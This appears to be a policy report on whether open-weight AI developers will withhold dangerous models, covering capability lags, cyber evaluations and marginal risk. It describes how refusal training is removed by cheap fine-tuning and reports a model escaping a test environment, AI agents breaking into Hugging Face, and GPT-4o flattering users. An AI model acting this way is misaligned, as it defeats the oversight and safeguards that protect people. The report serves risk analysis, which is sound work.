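# Whether developers of open-weight AI models will withhold them once they become dangerous

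## Open weights, safeguards and the argument that the lag will lengthen

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). Since 2023, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few other companies have published the weights of capable language models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private.

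Closed models have mostly reached new abilities before open-weight models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts this lag at under a year on prominent benchmarks. One argument is that the lag will grow without anyone forcing it, because once a model could help someone cause mass harm, say by attacking a power grid or making a pathogen, the companies that publish weights will see the danger and stop. If so, the most dangerous abilities will be available only through monitored services for longer, and governments will have less to do.

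### What a person can do with the weights

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a large language model as an enormous collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system predicts text well, and they hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone with a copy of a model's numbers and enough hardware can run it.

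Developers usually keep the training data and training code private even when they release the weights, which is why Bengio and colleagues distinguish "open-weight" from "open source". The distinction matters little to how dangerous a model is, because a person needs only the weights to run or alter it.

Some closed models are available only through a chat application, while others take requests from a customer's own software. A few developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In each case, requests pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can log them, refuse them, or close the account that sent them. Someone who has downloaded the weights does not need to go through the developer, and can run the model offline, change it in any way they know how, and pass on the result.

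Most of what people do with that freedom is useful. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting models to minority languages, drafting legal documents, and keeping sensitive data on one's own machines. Safety researchers also benefit, because some work on a model's internals requires direct access to its parameters, which they can't get through an API.

The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power to run and a lot of expertise to retrain, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, places the risk from such models mainly with well-resourced actors. But it also points out that the safeguards only have to be removed once, because a professional team can republish the altered model for people with far less skill to download.

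### Why publication is final and safeguards come off

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall them afterward. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real obstacle for casual users, but this does not affect copies people have already stored or re-hosted. The developer of an open-weight model can also offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

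*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

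The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse certain requests, runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs, watches accounts for patterns of abuse, may check who its customers are, and can patch a weakness the day it learns of it. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is contained in the weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the model, but users can leave them off. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, DeepSeek acknowledges in its risk policy of 3 December 2026 that the guardrails on its servers are not included in the weights, so it will run its tests without them on every model it plans to publish.

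That leaves refusal training as the only safeguard, and it is weak against anyone who can retrain the model. An attacker collects a small set of harmful requests paired with helpful answers and briefly trains the model on them. The model stops refusing but keeps most of its knowledge, because the original safety training changed how it responds to requests and removed little of the underlying knowledge. According to Tse and colleagues, the attacker need not write the examples, since the safety-trained model will produce them when prompted in the right way.

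*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, using LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data wore the safeguards down, so users can weaken them without meaning to. These are older models, but defences have not caught up. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second key update, found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse even the techniques that researchers had designed to resist such tampering. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, and that the realistic aim is to make the job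 expensive. (Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it well, is a different approach and a more promising one.)

This also happens outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

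*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers have removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, so restricting open weights blocks only one way of removing safeguards. The demonstration is sound, but the two cases are not equal. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, delete the altered model or withdraw the service, while the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these things.

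Better safety training does help against people who use a model without modifying it. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, which evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro at DeepSeek's request, found the August version substantially safer than the April one. Concordia also warned that malicious users with enough technical skill can get around the mechanisms behind these gains.

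### Why the lag matters

A closed developer whose model is very good at finding flaws in software can refuse to help attackers, or restrict the model to people it trusts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected organisations for defensive security work (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Bloomberg, November 2026). Such a restriction keeps the ability from others only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that is as good. Attackers can then download that model and remove any refusals it came with.

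So the lag is the time that a closed developer's caution gives others to prepare. Software makers can find and patch flaws before attackers have equivalent tools, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can tighten their screening of orders. They could do much of that work in two years but very little in three months. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as exposing the limits of safeguards that developers control.

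Attackers already use models from companies that publish weights. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This does not establish uplift, which is how much better the attackers did than they would have without the model.

### The main releasers

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models by releasing Llama in 2023, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a 2025 letter that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, but they no longer need to. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model R1, which performed about as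 well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, one of the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world, but by November 2026 it had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is younger and poorer than the big American laboratories. Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, makes the GLM series. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after vetted security partners had tested the model. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Mistral, a French company, is the best-known developer of open-weight models outside China and the United States. It publishes some of its models and sells access to others. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b,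 its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but it has kept its most capable models closed.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that the lag will lengthen on its own contains two predictions. The first is that the lag will lengthen, and the second is that the cause will be developers choosing to withhold dangerous models, either by keeping back the weights or by delaying their release. One could come true without the other, and both will come true only if all five of the following do.

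1. *A releaser can tell before publication that a model is dangerous.* This means testing the model as an attacker would have it, with the filters off and the refusals trained away. OpenAI did a version of this with gpt-oss, and reported that the adversarially fine-tuned models did not reach its threshold for high capability. If such tests miss things, a well-meaning company will publish a dangerous model by mistake and will have no way of recalling it. Good intentions further down the list are then no help.

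2. *Having seen the danger, it will choose not to publish.* Some companies have now put this in writing. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI calls for suspending a release when a model crosses a red line, and DeepSeek's December policy lets the weights of a frontier-level model out only if evaluation shows an adequate margin of safety. But a releaser could see the danger clearly and publish anyway, because it believes that defenders gain more than attackers, or because it judges the marginal risk to be small (the risk its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible). In that case the thresholds in its policy have no effect on what people can download, and the lag goes on depending on talent, data and chips.

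3. *Commercial interest will not override that choice.* Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 it had to stop taking new subscriptions, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company draw on hardware that other firms have already built. A company in that position gives up a lot by withholding. If money decides the matter, restraint will hold where it is cheap and give way where it is expensive. Money can also push towards closure, when a company would rather sell access than give a model away. The lag would then lengthen for reasons unrelated to danger, and could shrink again when the market changed.

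4. *Its government will not push it to publish, or will itself forbid publication.* Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI in July 2026, and in the same speech asked for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing insists on both and has not settled the balance. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, Announcement 48, that would add advanced AI models to the country's export-control catalogue. In the United States, a 2024 government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. A government that wants its country's models in use everywhere could lean on a reluctant company to publish. One that bans publication could lengthen the lag by itself, but then somebody has forced it, and the result depends on enforcement and on how many releasers the ban reaches.

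5. *Enough releasers will do this for the lag to grow.* The lag runs to the first open-weight model that matches the closed one, whoever publishes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest releaser could match a closed model after six months, the next after eight and a third after twelve. If the strongest alone withholds, the lag grows by two months. If the two strongest withhold, it doubles. And if a second company is only a week behind the first and publishes on schedule, the first company's restraint has bought a week.

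## Forms of withholding and how the lag is measured

A company can withhold weights in several ways and for several reasons. A lag that grows for commercial reasons looks the same on a chart as one that grows out of caution. Testing the prediction that developers will withhold dangerous models therefore requires separating the motives first, then checking what the published lag figures can show.

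### Ways of holding weights back

Some companies never release the weights of certain models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, releases the weights of some models but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Until a company releases a model's weights or announces a date, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the release is delayed or will never happen.

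Other developers release the weights after a delay. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. A delay adds at most its own length to the lag. Eleven days is too short to patch a power grid, but it gave British and American government evaluators time to report on the model before the planned release.

A company can also publish a smaller model and keep the big one, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini, which in effect delays the open release of a given level of capability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scores about 141. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150, and its o1, from December 2024, scores about 143. So OpenAI published a model roughly as capable as one it had been selling more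 than seven months earlier, though the error bars on the gpt-oss score are wide.

Finally, a developer can attach conditions to a release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Conditions on the model, like the safety margin in DeepSeek's December policy, can stop a release altogether. Conditions on the user are weaker. The paper cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A licence doesn't lengthen the lag for someone willing to break it, though giving the weights only to vetted laboratories lengthens it until one of them leaks the weights.

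(Removing a dangerous ability and publishing the rest is a different strategy, since the weights still come out.)

### Telling danger from the other reasons

A developer's own explanation for withholding a model is weak evidence of its motive. Citing danger sounds more responsible than citing profit, and a company under government pressure may not be free to mention that pressure. Whether the developer also withholds harmless models is better evidence.

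| Reason for holding a model back | What the developer does with its harmless models | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Goes on publishing them, including strong ones | Restraint starts at some level of dangerous ability |
| Revenue | Keeps back the ones that sell | It sells access to the model whose weights it keeps |
| State order | Follows the wording of the order | Companies in one country change course together and foreign rivals don't |
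| Weak or unfinished model | Publishes whichever ones are good enough | It doesn't sell the withheld model either, and later ships a better one |

This test is hard to apply because a company's most capable model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable. If the company keeps that model and publishes its smaller ones, danger and revenue explain the choice equally well. The informative cases are harmless models that sell well and dangerous models that would earn little. ByteDance's image and video generators are close to the first kind. People can abuse such models, but not to build a pathogen, so keeping the best ones closed looks like a commercial decision.

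Motives also differ inside a company. Technicians at Moonshot told a writer for The Strategist that their research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted a closed model because it would bring in more revenue.

### GPT-2, a hard case

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined a delay, smaller versions and conditional access. The company announced the model in February 2019 but initially withheld it, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared versions larger than the public ones with a few research partners under agreement.

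By the test above, OpenAI appears to have withheld the full model because of its danger. The company wasn't selling a language model, published the harmless version immediately, and released the full one after nine months in which it saw no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 is hard to classify because OpenAI was guessing about the danger, and in hindsight it guessed poorly. Critics at the time accused the company of seeking publicity. The test can't rule that out, because a company that wanted attention would also have released the small version and publicized its decision to withhold the large one. Withholding for danger is best defined as withholding a model because the developer believes it is dangerous, whether or not that belief is correct. GPT-2 probably meets that definition, and it also shows that fear can lengthen a delay even when no mass harm is in prospect.

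The delay also kept a model of that size from the public for less than nine months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published their own, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing.

GPT-3 came a year later, and the test gives a different result for it. OpenAI trained it in eight sizes and published none of them. The smallest had 125 million parameters, about as many as the GPT-2 version OpenAI had published on the first day, so it can't have been a threat to anybody, even if the largest might have been. To explain why it sold access through an API, OpenAI first cited the income, then the difficulty of running such large models, and only then that an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

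### How researchers measure the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to count the days between when a closed model first reached a given score and when an open-weight model matched it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on 3 December 2026 with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its level. By 3 December it was 93 days behind.

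The lag lengthened over those 29 days because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, not because Kimi had got worse. It drops on the day of such a release, so figures taken on release day show it at its lowest. Raschka's release-day figures are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, and they show no trend toward a longer lag from 2024 to 2026. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Without open-weight models from Chinese companies, the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

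Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For their May 2026 estimate, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then found the most recent date when the best closed model was no better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recomputed them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index.

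That rule favors open-weight models. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. Under the original rule, noisier scores also produce a shorter lag, because a model with wide error bars is harder to distinguish from a newer one.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at about three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Before rounding, that estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch calculated it by averaging over score levels instead of days. The change from three months to four is therefore not good evidence of the predicted lengthening. The lag also varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

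Most newer estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from the research nonprofit METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure agrees with Epoch's.

### Why a single figure misleads

Extrapolating the lag from one index can give a badly wrong forecast. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). He then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

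*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set can't compare models across all eras. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune harder for public tests, as Epoch AI suggests. Private tests may overstate the lag, however, because testers often use third-party hosts, which may serve a degraded copy of the model.

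The lag also depends on the hardware a user has. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla's figure compares hosted services. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 points below. The lag is much longer than four months for a person with a single good machine, but closer to that for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

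The most serious limitation is that the method measures only catching up that has already happened. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is how long open-weight developers took to reach 51. It does not measure how long they will take to reach 60, and it would have been the same if they had decided to stop at 55.

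### One dangerous ability can lag further than the rest

A general index can easily miss a change in one dangerous ability. Suppose an index is the plain average of twenty benchmarks, one of which tests writing software exploits. If an open model scores 0% on that benchmark and its closed rival scores 50%, the gap lowers the open model's index by only 2.5 points relative to its rival's. Slightly better mathematics scores could make up the difference.

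The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in cyber ability separately. In July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, and V4-Pro fell short of one released seven months before it. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because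 it struggles with long tasks.

The same institute had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the lag had shortened by mid-2026, whereas the argument predicts that it would lengthen. But AISI warns against projecting the result forward, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 that no open-weight model had yet been shown to match.

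Other cyber estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies that model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The six-to-seven-month lag is longer than Epoch's general lag of four months, though the two figures come from different periods. It is also at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two estimates use different tests, so this is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

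A model half a year behind can still do damage. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering patches that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Kimi K3 shows the clearest split between general and dangerous ability. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it far below the best closed models in cyber ability. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models could run any code they chose, the most severe outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 could do so on none. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average,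 compared with 28.5 for the leaders, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, so this lag does not look like withholding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, may explain it. If closed services refuse to write exploits, a model trained on their answers will learn least about writing them. This is a conjecture, but distillation of this kind would produce a lag in dangerous abilities without any restraint by the open-weight developer.

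Lags also differ between harmless subjects. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trail by about seven months on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, a skill nobody is withholding. A cyber lag of six or seven months is therefore within the range that ordinary differences between subjects produce.

### Where to start counting

The lag is usually measured from the day a closed model becomes available to the public. This was reasonable while closed developers sold their best models soon after finishing them, but it is less reasonable now that Anthropic has restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

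Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January, gives it to vetted security teams in April and sells it to everyone in July. An open-weight model matches it in October. The lag is nine months from completion, six from restricted access and three from public sale. The security teams had six months to use the closed model to look for flaws, and everyone else had three. If the developer had never sold the model, a measure based on public availability would have shown no lag, and the open-weight model might have looked like the leader.

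When closed developers become more cautious, the measured lag tends to shrink, even if open-weight developers haven't sped up. Restraint by open-weight developers lengthens it. If both groups hold back at once, as one would expect when they are worried about the same ability, the effects can cancel out and the published lag stays at four months.

Both of the main general estimates have this problem. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and lists this among the reasons its estimate may understate the true gap. AISI is better placed because it tested Mythos Preview while access was restricted. The most useful starting date for judging how much time defenders have is probably the day they first got access, with the public release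 date reported beside it.

### What withholding would look like in the data

A longer lag is weak evidence by itself, because a shortage of chips or researchers would lengthen it too. The best way to separate the two is to compare what an open-weight developer sells through its own service with what it publishes. If the hosted model keeps pace with the closed leaders while the published weights fall behind, the developer is withholding. If the hosted model falls behind as well, the company is probably just slower. (A company could also keep a dangerous model off its service, and then outsiders would see nothing.)

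This comparison also shows whether withholding a model affected the lag. In the spring of 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scores 149 in Epoch AI's data, only through its API. Three weeks later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 152. The difference is within the error, but Alibaba's decision evidently did not keep the public from getting weights of similar capability for long.

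The case that danger was the reason would be stronger if a gap opened between a developer's hosted and published models in cyber or biology while it went on publishing strong models for other subjects, and if the gap began at a recognisable level of ability. For example, if Z.ai published every model below some score on exploit writing within days and held every model above it for months, revenue would be a poor explanation. If every Chinese developer made the same change in one week, a state order would be a better explanation.

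The public record is still too thin to estimate how much withholding lengthens the lag. It contains release dates and benchmark scores for models that companies released, but very little about models they finished and kept. Estimating the effect would require knowing when developers completed each withheld model and how it scored on dangerous tasks. Without that information, real restraint could go unnoticed. For example, if open-weight developers get faster at catching up and also start delaying dangerous releases by two months, the lag might fall from six months to five, and it would look as if nobody had held anything back.

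## Whether a releaser can tell that a model is dangerous

The developer of an open-weight model can withhold it for being dangerous only if it discovers the danger before publication. A closed developer that misses something can still add a filter after launch. A releaser has to estimate how capable its model will be after other people have retrained it, connected it to other software and spent their own money on improving it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the task as testing a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

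The result depends on who those strangers are. A student with a rented graphics processor and a free weekend will get much less out of a model than a state laboratory with a year to work on it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists six things an evaluator should specify about the attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave these unstated or describe them inconsistently. Two companies can then both report that a model gives attackers little help but mean different things, because one assumed an amateur and the other a professional team.

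### OpenAI's worst-case test

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the gpt-oss models to allow more safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), published when the models came out in August, describes the testing.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with a skilled team, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars at most, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the company's best training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They produced a version that almost never refused requests and had lost little general ability. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and kept all of these private.

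The study tested whether the altered model reached the level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. It also compared the model with others that people could already use. The open-weight ones were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and the closed one was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High.

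In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and trailed it on the other three in-house tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. On most of the tests, though, some other open-weight model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the extra training.

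In cybersecurity the retraining hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, and neither model could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security puzzles. An attacker searching public code on their own machines might tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

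OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. The company published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision.

The conclusion looks sound for August 2025. Few attackers could have matched OpenAI's effort, and one of the study's main flaws exaggerates the danger gpt-oss added. The researchers did not retrain the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those. Other flaws make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, the tools around the model were basic, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter in building a weapon.

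The margin was also small. In July OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It therefore published a model about as good as o3 within weeks of deciding that a slightly better one needed extra safeguards.

### What Chinese developers have reported

When gpt-oss came out, developers of open-weight models usually showed that a model was safe by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples, and object that developers measure these refusal rates on the version they release, while a determined attacker will use an altered one.

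The Chinese developers' reports from 2025 have the same limitation. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* that September, rated the model's answers to unsafe prompts with and without the risk controls on DeepSeek's servers. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 compared its responses to hostile prompts with those of rival open-weight models. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 covered reasoning, coding and languages, and had no section on dangerous capabilities. The first two showed how the models responded when an ordinary user asked for something harmful, but none of the three estimated how dangerous a hostile expert could make the model by modifying it.

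DeepSeek's December 2026 policy improves on this by committing the company to test its models without the server-side filters. But the policy is a promise about future models, and testing without filters is weaker than testing a model that has been retrained to be as dangerous as possible.

Much of the public evidence on what Chinese models can do comes from foreign governments. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI judged it about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore somewhat better at cyberattacks than its general ability suggested, whereas Kimi K3, a month later, was much worse. A developer can't judge how dangerous a model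 is from ordinary benchmark scores, because they can understate or overstate the danger.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model helped write exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

### Marginal risk

Both the gpt-oss study and the arguments about Chinese models rely on marginal risk, which counts only the risk that a release adds. There is a good case for this standard. If one company has published a model that can help with some kind of attack, and a second company withholds an equally capable one, attackers will download the first. Withholding the second model makes nobody safer and deprives legitimate users of it, including defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, the site used open-weight models to help fight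 them off, according to The Decoder. A standard that ignored the alternatives would also count it against a model when it provided information that people could find in a textbook.

Small increases in risk can compound into a large one over many releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack without AI, and that every developer accepts a release if it raises that chance by no more than a quarter of its level after the previous release. If each release raises it by the full quarter, the chance is 1.25% after the first release, about 3% after five and 9.3% after ten. The attack is then about nine times as likely to succeed, although every developer followed the rule. The tenth release alone adds almost two percentage points, more than the whole risk at the start.

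If the developers had measured every release against the original 1% and agreed to stop once the chance had doubled, the fourth model would have failed, at 2.4%. But a baseline that moves with each release never stops a developer who advances in small enough steps. It also lets companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai justify their releases by pointing to each other's latest models.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge this problem in their own method. They warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually raise the frontier to dangerous levels without any one of them being a clear jump, and they recommend judging absolute risk as well. Their study did so by testing whether gpt-oss reached the High capability threshold at all. A fixed ceiling prevents this gradual rise, but the original objection applies again, because a company that respects the ceiling may be withholding capabilities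 that a rival has already released.

I would not throw the standard out on this account.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a company deciding whether withholding its own model would achieve anything, but it works poorly for deciding how much total danger to allow from all releases combined.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The British and American institutes released their joint assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The assessment's results depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

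| | GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser-engine flaws, out of 41, on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 adds no new ability compared with the closed models. It scores eight points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on these tests, and gets six steps further in the network. The gain over having no model at all is larger still. The closed models are a doubtful baseline because the testers had switched off the safeguards that come with the public versions. An attacker would have to get past those safeguards, while Kimi K3's own did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

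Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack in one run out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a foothold in the network. The simulation was easier than a real network because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers had built in. The strongest closed models finished it in six or seven runs out of ten.

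The assessment was also much narrower than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. It tested only cyber ability, not biology. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They report no attempt to retrain it. Their scores are best read as a minimum, since an attacker with the weights and money could improve the model.

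It is hard to say whether Moonshot should have taken the results as a warning, because the institutes set no level at which a developer ought to stop. A company could cite the 44-point gap to the leaders on ExploitBench as reassurance, or the completed attack and the missing safeguards as reasons to wait. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence. According to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the security company Frontier Security later said that Kimi K3 had got out of a British test environment, as models from American developers had got out of theirs.

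### Harm that appears after release

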